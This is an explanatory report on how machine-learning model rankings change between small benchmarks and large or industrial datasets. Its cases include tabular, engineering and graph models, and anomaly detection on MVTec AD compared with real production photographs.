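The floor, a, is the error that remains however much data the model gets, because some labels are noisy and the model cannot express some patterns. The second term is the extra error caused by limited data. A flexible model often has a lower floor but a larger b, because it needs more examples to learn the right pattern.

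Suppose a small model has an error of 0.10 + 1/√n and a large one has an error of 0.04 + 3/√n:

| Training examples | Small model's error | Large model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| 1,111 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The curves cross where 2/√n = 0.06, which gives n = (2/0.06)², or about 1,100. A firm with 100,000 labelled photographs that relies on a benchmark with 500 training examples will pick the small model, which will make twice as many mistakes as the large one would. A larger test set would not prevent this, because the small model really is better after training on 500 examples.

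The crossing point is hard to predict. If the small model's floor were 6% instead of 10%, the curves would cross at 10,000 examples. If one model had both the lower floor and the smaller b, the curves would never cross.

The firm can get a hint of how the models would rank on more data by also training both on 250 of the 500 examples. The large model's error is then 23.0% and the small one's is 16.3%, so doubling the data to 500 shrinks the gap from 6.6 points to 2.9. But extrapolating from two points magnifies chance errors. If each error rate came from a separate test on 1,000 photographs, the estimate of the large model's floor would have a standard error of about 5 points, too large to distinguish a floor of 4% from one of 10%. Real curves can also be less regular than the formula, as double descent shows.

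Rankings on small datasets can reverse on large ones, and the best-known example in deep learning is vision transformers against convolutional networks. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Convolutional networks, such as Inception, use sliding filters, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. In 2020, transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but they did better after pretraining on about 300 million images. Better training methods later narrowed the gap between models trained only on ImageNet.

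### Engineering models trained on 20 to 500 examples

Engineers train neural networks to replace slow simulations, such as calculations of the airflow around a car. Each training example requires a full simulation, so a company may have only a few dozen. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) tested how model rankings change at this scale by comparing 66 models on seven tasks, using nine source datasets arranged into 28 test configurations.

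They trained the models on 20, 50, 100 and 200 examples. For image generation they used 50, 100, 200 and 500, because the standard quality measure is unreliable on very small samples. All models in a task had the same limits on training time, but each kept the settings recommended by its developers. They ranked the models by comparing every pair on all the quality measures for the task, giving less weight to measures that largely repeat each other.

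The table shows the top model at each size. Scalar prediction means predicting single numbers, such as a wheel's mass, and field prediction means predicting values across a surface or volume, such as air pressure. The first task has two rows because different models were compared on tables and on time series.

| Task | Smallest size | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar prediction from tables | TabPFN | TabPFN | TabPFN | NODE |
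| Scalar prediction from time series | CNN-LSTM | TCN | TCN | DAST |
| Image generation | VAE | DDPM | DDPM | DDPM |
| Scalar prediction from images | SimpleCNN | SimpleCNN | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Field prediction in 2D | U-Net++ | U-Net++ | U-Net++ | FPN |
| Shape generation in 3D | DeepSDF | DeepSDF | DeepSDF | PointFlow |
| Scalar prediction from 3D shapes | Point Transformer-Small | DGCNN | Point Transformer-Small | Point Transformer-Small |
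| Field prediction in 3D | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE |

The leader changed with dataset size in six of the seven tasks, but not all of these changes were lasting reversals. In scalar prediction from 3D shapes, the original leader lost first place at 50 examples and regained it at 100. In 2D field prediction, the top two models were almost tied at 50 and 100 examples, so a slightly different ranking formula could swap them. In the time-series task, which is to predict how long an engine will last, no model trained on 20 engines did noticeably better than always predicting the average, so ranking first at that size meant little.

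The clearest change in ranking is in image generation. With 50 training images, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild them, ranked first on all three datasets. From 100 images on, DDPM, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, ranked first. Lee and colleagues trained each model three times, and ranking the three runs separately gave the same leaders at every size. The VAE is the simpler design, but it still has 50.7 million parameters, compared with DDPM's 71.4 million.

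Capacity had its largest effect in predicting a wheel's mass from its 3D shape. With 20 training wheels, the full Point Transformer, which has 12.1 million parameters, predicted the mean mass for every wheel. A narrower version with 0.8 million parameters distinguished light wheels from heavy ones. Its R² (the share of the variation in mass that its predictions explain) was about 0.60, compared with zero for always predicting the mean. With 200 wheels, the best model reached about 0.93. A researcher who had tried only the full network on 20 wheels might have concluded that the shapes contain no information about mass.

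Fewer parameters did not always help. GeoFLARE, with 26.4 million, led 3D field prediction even with 20 training examples. Its advantage over a closely related network was largest at that size, with 8.4% lower error, and shrank to 2.2% with 200 examples. Pretraining did not always help either. Two large networks pretrained to estimate depth in photographs, with 61 and 122 million parameters, did worse than predicting the mean on one fluid-pressure task at every dataset size. A U-Net with 7.9 million parameters and no pretraining did well on all four 2D field datasets. But the larger pretrained network came first at depth estimation with 20 training images, the task closest to its pretraining.

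Lee and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

- Some generators got worse with more data. On engine brackets, the gap between DeepSDF's shapes and real ones more than doubled between 20 and 200 examples. The researchers attribute such reversals to unstable training and treat the affected rankings as indicative only.
- In two tasks, the published ranking relies on single training runs. For 3D shape generation at 50 examples, the leader's margin of 42% almost disappeared after averaging three runs.
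- Coverage is uneven. GeoFLARE ran only on the car-aerodynamics dataset it was built for, so the one task with a constant leader is not a clean exception.

They also conclude that success on large academic datasets is a weak predictor of success on small engineering ones. They took the academic results from the models' original papers and did not run new tests. They did not vary the amount and type of data separately, so they make no claim about a distinct effect of industrial data.

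The leaderboard's largest training set has 500 examples, so the results can't show which models would lead with 100,000. Narnia Labs, a South Korean company where all three researchers work, runs the leaderboard and contributes datasets to it. The company also develops its own models, which it leaves out of the published rankings.

### From thousands of rows to millions

Companies often choose a model by its results on small public datasets and then train it on far more data. This is common with tables, where each row describes a customer, a sale or an insurance policy. The standard test suites contain tables of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 rows, while an insurer may have millions.

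Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, measured learning curves in this larger range. The task was to predict the number of claims on each policy, using about 4.5 million car insurance records. Richman held back a tenth of the records for testing and trained eight families of models on increasingly large subsets of the rest, from 202,000 rows to 4.03 million. Each subset included all of the previous one, so the curves reflect added data rather than a new sample.

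The table gives the scores of four of the eight families, with their ranks among all eight. The scores are Poisson deviance, a measure of error for counts, so lower is better. TabM is a network that acts as an ensemble of slightly different networks sharing most of their parameters. The hybrid combines TabM with a transformer.

| Model family | 202,000 rows | 1.01 million | 4.03 million |
|---|---|---|---|
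| Traditional linear model | 0.29343 (5th) | 0.29236 (8th) | 0.29200 (8th) |
| Plain network | 0.29424 (8th) | 0.29166 (joint 3rd) | 0.29058 (4th) |
| Hybrid | 0.29282 (1st) | 0.29147 (1st) | 0.29056 (3rd) |
| TabM | 0.29380 (7th) | 0.29163 (2nd) | 0.28984 (1st) |

TabM rose from seventh place to first, and the plain network overtook the linear model. The best model size also changed within families. Among the TabM versions that Richman trained on every subset, a small one was best up to a million rows, and the largest was best from three million upward.

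The differences look tiny because most of the deviance comes from the randomness of accidents, which no model can predict. Richman estimates that even a perfect model would have a deviance of 0.28749. With all the data, the linear model exceeds that by 0.00451 and TabM by 0.00235, so TabM removes almost half of the linear model's avoidable error.

In the worked example, the models had different floors and improved at the same rate. Richman instead fits a shared floor and lets the rate differ:

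deviance = 0.28749 + A/n^α.

The exponent α is 0.31 for TabM and 0.09 for the linear model, so each doubling of the data removes about 19% of TabM's remaining avoidable error but only 6% of the linear model's. Curves with different exponents must cross somewhere, though the crossing may lie outside the range of available dataset sizes.

TabM overtook the hybrid at around two million rows, though the exact point is unclear. At that size, TabM was slightly ahead when Richman averaged the predictions of five training runs, but the hybrid was ahead in all five one-to-one comparisons of single runs. From three million rows up, TabM was ahead in all five.

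The results come from one insurer's data, split at random. The comparison did not include boosted trees, a popular method for tables that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Richman also did not tune each model thoroughly. The study shows that 200,000 rows were not enough to settle the ranking, but it doesn't show how a ranking on 1,000 rows would carry over to larger datasets, because even its smallest training set was larger than most benchmark tables.

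### When more than the size changes

Large industrial datasets usually differ from small public ones in more than size, so it is hard to attribute a change in ranking to size. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks of tabular data. Most had fewer than 100,000 rows and fewer than 60 columns, and 11 had some form of data leakage. The researchers then assembled eight industrial datasets on problems such as loan defaults and delivery times. These have 98 to 1,026 input columns and up to 10.6 million rows.

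Of four kinds of improvement that had worked on the earlier benchmarks, two also worked when retested on industrial data: averaging several networks, and a richer way of feeding numbers into a network. Longer training recipes and retrieval mostly did not. Two retrieval models, which predict a new row's label partly by looking up similar training rows, had beaten boosted trees by a clear margin on earlier benchmarks. On the industrial data, their average ranks were 5.6 and 6.0, behind a plain network at 5.0 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 2.9. An average of several plain networks with the richer number inputs ranked best, at 2.4. The ranks varied a lot between datasets, so the gap between 2.4 and 2.9 is only weak evidence that this average is better than XGBoost.

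Size is probably not the main cause of this reshuffle. To limit computation, Rubachev and colleagues cut the largest datasets down, and no experiment used more than 605,000 rows. They suspect that the reshuffle came from the many overlapping columns and from changes over time that make old rows a poor guide to new ones. To test the effect of time, they compared random splits with splits of the same size in which all the test rows came later than the training rows. The order of the models changed, and XGBoost's lead over the networks often shrank. A firm that predicts next month's deliveries could therefore pick the wrong model from a randomly split benchmark, even one as large as its own dataset.

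In graph learning, the small benchmarks hardly gave a reliable ranking to begin with. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of different graph networks is almost statistically identical on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and their ranking depends on how researchers split the papers into training and test sets. Another study they cite reports that 42% of Cora's papers and 62% of CiteSeer's leak information between their features and labels.

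A bigger obstacle is that most models developed on small graphs can't run on much larger ones. A method that holds a whole graph in memory works for Cora's 2,700 papers but not for a network of 100 million, so the best model on a small benchmark may be unusable on a large graph.

Hu and colleagues designed the Open Graph Benchmark to expose this problem. Its 15 datasets fall into three size classes. Even the graphs in the small class have more than 100,000 nodes or a million links, and the largest have about 100 million nodes. The datasets also use more realistic splits, such as training on older papers and testing on newer ones.

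The change of split matters because larger size alone had not made earlier benchmarks hard. One protein network has 56,944 nodes, about 20 times as many as Cora, but researchers trained on 83% of them. Models soon reached 99.5 out of 100 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

### A large network that wins on small tables

Large models can work well on small datasets, although the worked example might suggest otherwise. The clearest example is TabPFN, a transformer for tables. Its latest version has 220 million parameters, yet it does best on tables far too small to train such a network from scratch.

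TabPFN can do this because it doesn't train on the user's table. Its developer, Prior Labs, pretrains it on artificial tables. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original version learned from millions of them, generated from random systems of causes and effects. For each table, the network had to predict missing labels from the labelled rows, so it learned a general method for learning from tables. When a user supplies labelled rows and new ones, TabPFN predicts labels for the new rows without changing its parameters. In the learning curve, pretraining reduces b, the penalty for having little data, so a large network no longer needs a large dataset to do well.

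Lee and colleagues found that TabPFN, given 20 rows of data on concrete mixtures, predicted the concrete's strength with an R² of 0.61. XGBoost reached 0.51 and a plain network 0.35, while LightGBM, which uses boosted trees as XGBoost does, did no better than predicting the mean. At 200 rows, TabPFN no longer led overall on tabular data, but that ranking combines only two datasets. TabPFN led on much larger tables in other tests, so 200 rows is not a general limit.

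The first version of TabPFN was limited to 1,000 rows. TabPFN compares rows with one another, and *Tydra* (2026) explains that the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of rows. The second version handled 10,000 rows and was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), and the third handles a million.

TabPFN's advantage over XGBoost has tended to shrink as tables grow. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the network beat XGBoost on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows, and on 87% of larger datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Both programs ran with default settings, and XGBoost usually benefits from tuning.

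*Beyond IID* (2026), a study by researchers from Prior Labs and several universities, compared 11 models on 142 datasets of up to a million rows. Pretrained table models led on small tables with random splits and remained competitive up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional networks did better on larger tables and when the test rows came from groups not in the training data, such as a new hospital.

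The pretrained models' loss on large tables is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of their scores were assumed. Two of the three models, including TabPFN-2.6, did not run on more than 100,000 rows, so the study filled in their missing scores with those of an untuned random forest.

The newest version does run on these tables. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a variant that uses extra computation for each prediction ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a suite of 51 mostly small and medium-sized tables. The standard version also ranks first overall on the datasets from *Beyond IID*. But tuned and averaged conventional networks still do better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tests with new groups or later periods.

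Some of the weakness on new groups and later periods may come from dataset size, because many of the datasets that test predictions over time are also large. When Prior Labs left out all tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on both new groups and later periods. But for some of the grouped datasets, the company departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure by giving its own models each row's group.

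## How far do scores fall between inspection benchmarks and real production?

PatchCore, an inspection method that stores descriptions of good parts, scores 99.1% AUROC on MVTec AD but only 88.0% on photographs from a real production line. GLASS, a newer method, falls from 99.9% to 79.2%. Even at 88%, a threshold that catches nearly all the bad parts also flags most of the good ones, which limits the method's usefulness to a factory. The small size of the benchmark explains only part of the drop.

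### Learning from good parts

A factory usually has few photographs of bad parts, and it can't predict every way a part could be defective. Anomaly detection avoids both problems by learning only from photographs of good parts. The method gives each new photograph an anomaly score, which measures how much the photograph differs from the good ones, and the factory flags every part whose score is above a chosen threshold.

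According to *MIAD* (2022), MVTec AD has 3,629 training photographs, all of good parts. Its test set has 467 photographs of good parts and 1,258 of defective ones, an average of 31 and 84 for each of the 15 categories.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which requires no threshold because it depends only on whether defective parts score higher than good ones. The 12 good and 30 defective toothbrushes make 360 good-defective pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by 0.28 percentage points.

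### PatchCore's memory of normal patches

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore. It works in five steps:

1. **Prepare the photographs.** PatchCore shrinks each good photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and cuts off the edges, which leaves 224 × 224.
2. **Describe the patches.** A network pretrained on ImageNet turns the photograph into a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 patches, each described by a list of numbers. PatchCore takes these numbers from the middle layers of the network, because the last layers are specialised for ImageNet's everyday objects. It also averages each description with those of the neighbouring patches, so small shifts in position matter less.
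3. **Store the descriptions.** For a category with 200 to 300 photographs, this produces about 200,000 descriptions, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026).
4. **Thin them out.** PatchCore repeatedly picks the description that is farthest from all those it has already picked. This keeps unusual but normal patches, which a random selection would often lose.
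5. **Score new photographs.** For each patch of a new photograph, PatchCore finds the distance to the nearest stored description. The largest of the 784 distances determines the anomaly score.

Leaving out a small adjustment for rare normal patches, the score of a photograph x is

score(x) = max over patches p of x ( min over stored descriptions m ‖p − m‖ ).

Keeping only 1% of the descriptions lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD from 99.1% to 99.0%. The score depends on the most unusual patch, so one scratched patch is enough to flag a part, but a harmless shadow can be enough too.

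### How scores reached 99.9%

Roth and colleagues compared PatchCore with earlier methods, whose AUROC on MVTec AD ranged from 85.5% to 97.9%. Combining three pretrained networks raised PatchCore's score to 99.6%, and GLASS reached 99.9% in 2024.

In some categories there is nothing left to improve. *MambaADv2* (2026) lists seven methods that all score 99.9% or 100% on bottles. On toothbrushes, it reports 99.4% for SimpleNet, 99.7% for DeSTSeg and 100% for PatchCore, which correspond to two, one and no pairs in the wrong order out of 360.

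An AUROC near 100% still allows some mistakes. PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test photographs at the threshold that worked best on them. A factory would have to choose its threshold before inspecting the parts, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) criticise two common practices that can raise published scores. The first is best-epoch reporting, or publishing the best test score from any epoch (pass through the training data). PatchCore can't benefit from this because it has no training passes.

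The second practice is cutting off the edges of the photographs, as PatchCore does in its first step. Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels discards 23% of the image. This removes possible false alarms near the edges, but a factory that did the same would miss any defect there.

### A retest on production photographs

Baitieva and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel retested eight methods under uniform rules. They fixed the number of epochs in advance, left the photographs uncropped, used the same image size throughout, and gave nearly all the methods the same pretrained network. One of their datasets, VAD, has 5,000 photographs of a single type of part, with more than 20 kinds of defect from real production.

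They also reported the share of good parts that a method passes when the threshold lets through 2% of the bad ones, a figure that factories use.

| Method | AUROC on VAD | Good parts cleared, with 2% of bad parts missed |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% |
| RD4AD | 84.7% | 20.1% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| CSFlow | 82.2% | 17.1% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7% | 5.3% |
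| DRAEM | 57.7% | 1.8% |

The three lowest-ranked methods train on artificial defects. For example, GLASS and DRAEM paste foreign textures onto photographs of defect-free parts, and SimpleNet adds random noise to the features extracted from such photographs. Real defects on this part may look too different from the artificial ones for this training to help.

### What the second figure means for a factory

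Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are bad. If it uses MMR and accepts two missed defects, the system clears about 2,730 of the 9,900 good parts. People still have to inspect the other 7,270 or so parts, including 98 bad ones. With PatchCore, which has a higher AUROC than MMR, they have to inspect about 8,360. DRAEM does only as well as a program that clears 2% of all parts at random.

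AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all bad parts, while the threshold depends on the few that are hardest to detect. Suppose 90% of bad parts score higher than every good part, and the other 10% are so subtle that they score like good ones. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. To miss only 2% of all bad parts, the factory can let through at most a fifth of the subtle ones. Because those score like good parts, the same threshold clears only about a fifth of the good parts.

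A small test set makes this threshold unreliable. Two percent of 84 bad parts, the MVTec AD average, is 1.7 parts, so the threshold depends on the one or two defects with the lowest scores. If a factory sets the highest threshold that misses no more than 2% of the defects it has collected, the miss rate on new defects of the same kinds could be higher:

| Defects collected | Missed at the threshold | Possible miss rate on new defects, at 95% confidence |
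|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | up to 9.5% |
| 84 | 1 | up to 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | up to 2.9% |

The share of good parts cleared is just as uncertain. In the example with subtle defects, if each test included 30 bad parts, three of them subtle, the measured share would fall between 2% and 63% in nine out of ten tests, although the true share is 20%.

### Damaged goods in Amazon's warehouses

*Kaputt* (2025) presents a much larger dataset, with 238,421 photographs of 48,376 retail items from Amazon's logistics operations. People labelled 100,267 of them and found defects such as tears, dents and spills in 29,316. The unlabelled photographs are references, up to three per item, which mostly show the item undamaged. No item appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

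| Method | Training on Kaputt | AUROC | Defects caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | none | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five example defects | none | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50 | labelled defects | 88.4% | 30.0% |
| Small vision transformer | labelled defects | 94.3% | 59.4% |

Without training on the dataset, no method scored above 57%, which is only slightly better than chance. But the language model dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how current ones would score.

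If 100 of 10,000 items are damaged, the best trained network catches about 59 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so most of the items it flags are fine. Some of the missed defects may be minor, because the labels include small dents that leave the product acceptable. Catching more defects would require a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

Kaputt changes the task as well as the dataset size, so size alone doesn't explain this gap. In MVTec AD, PatchCore gets at least 60 photographs of a single kind of object, usually in the same position. In Kaputt it gets at most three of each item, and the items lie in random positions. The researchers examined 50 of PatchCore's false alarms and attributed 42 to differences between the tested item and its references, such as a new pose or different packaging.

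One experiment isolated the effect of having few defective examples by reducing their share of the training photographs from about 29% to 1%. The AUROC of a trained network fell to 74.4%. If the researchers kept all the good photographs, the network still had about 600 defective ones, many more than most small benchmarks offer.

### MVTec AD 2

A benchmark can also be made harder without changing the task. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to MVTec AD because the leading methods often differed by less than one point on the original. The new dataset has more than 8,000 high-resolution photographs of eight kinds of object, including transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and good parts that vary a lot in appearance.

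MVTec, the company behind both datasets, keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret and scores submissions on its own server. Researchers therefore can't choose an epoch or a threshold by checking those answers directly, although repeated submissions could still reveal something about them.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports pixel-level F1 scores on the secret part. The second column shows results for the same scenes under a mix of familiar and new lighting.

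| Method | Usual lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the best earlier entry | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Like PatchCore, SuperADD stores descriptions of normal patches, so PatchCore's 3.7% doesn't show that this approach fails on hard objects. SuperADD uses a much stronger pretrained network, with about 840 million parameters, and examines the photograph in overlapping pieces so that the result depends less on where things are in the image. Unlike AUROC, F1 also depends on the threshold.

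SuperADD sets its threshold without using any images of defects. It keeps one in eight of the good training photographs out of its memory, finds the distance that 95% of their patches stay below, and multiplies it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. SuperAD, the method it builds on, used the test labels to pick the best threshold for each kind of object.

SuperADD scores only three points lower under new lighting, a much smaller loss than its shortfall from a perfect score. The remaining errors must come mainly from the objects and defects themselves. Roming and colleagues report that the method often fails to detect thin scratches, missing pieces and single hairs.

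### Few examples or few kinds of defect

More training examples don't always solve the problem. On MVTec AD, PatchCore matched the previous best method with a fifth of the good photographs, so a shortage of good examples hardly limited scores there. On VAD, Baitieva and colleagues trained two other methods with 1,000 photographs of defective parts and got AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, barely above the 88.0% PatchCore reached without seeing any defects. Labelled defects helped the small vision transformer much more on Kaputt, which has far more of them, so the VAD result may reflect the two methods as much as the data.

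Another suspicion is that benchmarks are easy because people make the defects by hand in a laboratory. The eight datasets in the main comparison by Baitieva and colleagues give little support to this idea:

| Dataset | Source of defects | Includes missing or misassembled parts | Best AUROC | Most good parts cleared, with 2% of bad parts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPDD | real | no | 96.8% | 82.8% |
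| BTAD | real | no | 95.5% | 71.5% |
| SensumSODF | real | no | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| VisA | laboratory | no | 95.0% | 67.4% |
| Real-IAD, 8 categories | laboratory | no | 93.2% | 46.3% |
| VAD | real | yes | 88.0% | 27.6% |
| VIADUCT, 12 categories | real | yes | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| MVTec LOCO | laboratory | yes | 84.3% | 30.4% |

The highest AUROC is on real defects and the lowest is on laboratory ones, but the kind of defect predicts the score better than whether it is real or from a laboratory. The best AUROC is below 89% on all three datasets with missing or misassembled parts and above 93% on the other five.

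PatchCore's design suggests why. If a screw is missing, the bare surface underneath may look like the bare surface elsewhere on a good part, so every patch looks normal even though the part is defective. To detect the missing screw, a method has to learn which patches belong together.

Eight datasets are too few to prove that these defects cause the difference, since the datasets also differ in many other ways. Some are less varied than they look. Baitieva and colleagues note that a real-world dataset, such as MPDD, may show only a few defective objects from several sides.

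### Changes in the photographs

To measure the effect of distribution shift, researchers can keep the objects and defects the same and change only how the photographs look. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* did this with ten MVTec AD categories by replacing the plain backgrounds with random textures. The scores, which appear to be pixel-level AUROC, fell by an average of 1.8 points for a method called U-Flow, 9.1 for PatchCore and 16.8 for MMR. (The paper's text gives the range as 1.7 to 16 points.)

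Changes in lighting or camera position can also lower scores. Baitieva and colleagues added blur, noise, shadows, colour changes or slight rotations to the test photographs in VAD and two other datasets. On VAD, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 88.0% to 69.4%. RD4AD's average across the three datasets fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly below chance. These methods flag any difference from photographs of defect-free items, so they can't distinguish a new shadow from a new defect.

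Artificial changes may be harsher than real ones. The AeBAD dataset contains photographs of aero-engine blades taken against different backgrounds, in different lighting and from different angles. PatchCore's AUROC on this dataset was 75.2% under the training conditions. It fell by about one point with new backgrounds or new lighting, but by 15 points with a new camera angle, a drop that a factory with a fixed camera can avoid.

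Moving to another site changes several of these conditions at once. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to outline objects in Amazon's storage containers. When tested on containers from another warehouse, the network's average precision fell from 0.72 to 0.25. An inspection network would face similar changes in background, scale and mix of objects, although this one did not look for defects.

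*ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printed surfaces from a factory floor, argues that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so make methods look more widely applicable than they are. MVTec AD does have such conditions, but a factory that controls its camera, lighting and background as tightly is less likely to see scores fall for this reason.

### The metric and the testing rules

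Some of the drop comes from measuring different things. Pixel-level AUROC is especially lenient because almost all pixels are normal. If a scratch covers 1,000 pixels of a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph, a method with a false alarm rate of only 1% wrongly marks about 10,000 normal pixels, ten times the area of the scratch.

*AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method for the pills in MVTec AD has a pixel-level AUROC of 98.7%, yet gives one normal pill higher anomaly scores than one defective pill. The paper proposes a metric for how much of each defect a method finds when it marks only 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 pixels of normal photographs as defective, which is 10 to 100 pixels in a photograph of a million pixels. Under this metric, MVTec AD is not close to solved.

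The retest's uniform rules may also have lowered some methods' scores. Baitieva and colleagues shrank all photographs to 256 × 256 pixels, which can erase small defects. At 512 × 512 pixels, the share of good parts that PatchCore cleared rose from 39.0% to 56.6% on the Real-IAD categories, but only from 16.5% to 21.0% on VAD. Low resolution therefore explains little of PatchCore's poor result on VAD.

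The fixed number of epochs mattered more for some networks. In a separate experiment on VAD, Baitieva and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data, including defective photographs, and used it to decide when to stop training:

| Method | AUROC with fixed training | Epochs | AUROC with early stopping | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 68.4% | 160 | 82.5% | 12 |
| RD4AD | 84.4% | 200 | 86.6% | 35 |
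| CSFlow | 81.8% | 240 | 84.5% | 65 |

SimpleNet's 14-point gain shows that it gets much worse when it trains for too long on this part. The gain is not test-set inflation, because the researchers did not use the test data to decide when to stop. When researchers pick the best epoch by test score, the result includes both a real gain of this kind and some luck. A new factory may get neither, because it has no photographs of defective parts to use in deciding when to stop.

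Even with early stopping, SimpleNet stays below PatchCore's 88.0%. Selection on the test data may therefore explain part of the difference between SimpleNet's benchmark and production scores, but not all of it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the background experiment, PatchCore scored 98.2% and U-Flow 98.1% on the original photographs. With new backgrounds, PatchCore scored 89.1% and U-Flow 96.3%. The original scores gave no reason to prefer U-Flow, although it handled the change far better.

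Researchers call this problem underspecification. Several models can be equally accurate on the training and test data but differ in situations the data don't contain, so nobody can tell from the data which model is right. One model might classify a toothbrush by its bristles, and another by the whole photograph, including the background. If the background is always the same, both models can score 100%. Two copies of the same network trained from different random seeds can also differ in this way.

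Underspecification differs from overfitting because both models do well on new photographs from the same source. It also differs from chance error, because testing on photographs of another 10,000 toothbrushes against the same plain background would make both scores more precise but leave them tied. A much smaller set of photographs with varied backgrounds could reveal a difference between the models.

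## When is a small dataset enough, and how should it be used?

A small dataset is enough when the decision depends on a large difference. Suppose a factory's current system catches 70% of defective parts, a new network catches 95%, and the two disagree on 29% of those parts. A comparison on 36 defective parts has an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the systems caught 94% and 95% and disagreed on 3% of the defective parts, the comparison would need about 2,400 of them to have the same chance.

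Many tasks will also never have a large dataset. In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 4*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng points out that no company has a million photographs of scratched phones, because it would have had to make and throw away a million phones. A scratch detector therefore has to work with 100 images, or even 10. Even large datasets can have too few examples of rare cases. A model trained on 100,000 X-rays that include only a few hernias can score well overall and still do badly on hernias.

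### Averaging over many small datasets

Ng proposes benchmarks that consist of many small datasets, so that researchers can average their results. Suppose method A beats method B by some average amount across all tasks. On a single task, the true difference departs from that average with a standard deviation of τ, because some tasks suit one method better. The measured difference on each dataset also has a standard error of s. With m independent datasets, the average difference has a standard error of

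√((τ² + s²)/m).

Let τ be 3 points, and let the two methods disagree on 20% of test examples:

| Test data | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 100 examples | 5.4 points | 15.1 points |
| One dataset of 3,000 examples | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 datasets of 100 examples | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The last two rows contain the same number of examples. The single large dataset precisely measures the difference on one task but provides little evidence about other tasks.

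This precision applies only to the average. If A leads by 2 points on average, it still loses on about a quarter of the tasks. A factory with one task can therefore use such a benchmark to make a sensible first choice, but it has to check that choice on its own parts.

### Specialised methods against a tuned baseline

In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from five datasets and retested ten methods designed for small datasets and published between 2017 and 2021. They allowed no pretraining or outside data, and their baseline was an ordinary network trained with the standard cross-entropy loss.

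Brigato and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning trials on a given dataset. They tuned on validation data, ran the tuning three times, and trained ten networks with each of the three resulting settings. The table gives the average accuracy over those 30 runs, with every class counting equally.

| Dataset | Training images | Baseline, default settings | Baseline, tuned | Harmonic Networks |
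|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10, everyday objects | 500 | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.0% |
| CUB, bird species | 5,994 | 53.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| ISIC 2018, skin lesions | 560 | 57.3% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 500 | 83.5% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| CLaMM, medieval handwriting | 600 | 48.1% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Average | | 57.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Only Harmonic Networks, a method from 2019, clearly beat the tuned baseline. It uses fixed wave-like filters and learns only how to combine them. The other nine methods averaged between 61.3% and 69.8%. All ten beat the baseline when it was run with default settings, which explains how their developers could report progress.

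The developers of the cosine loss, for example, reported that it scored 67.6% on CUB, against 51.9% for their baseline. In the retest it scored 66.9%, but the tuned baseline scored 70.8%. The default settings came from work on large datasets. In the examples Brigato and colleagues list, the tuned baseline took training steps at least 20 times smaller than the default and penalised large parameters at least 20 times as strongly.

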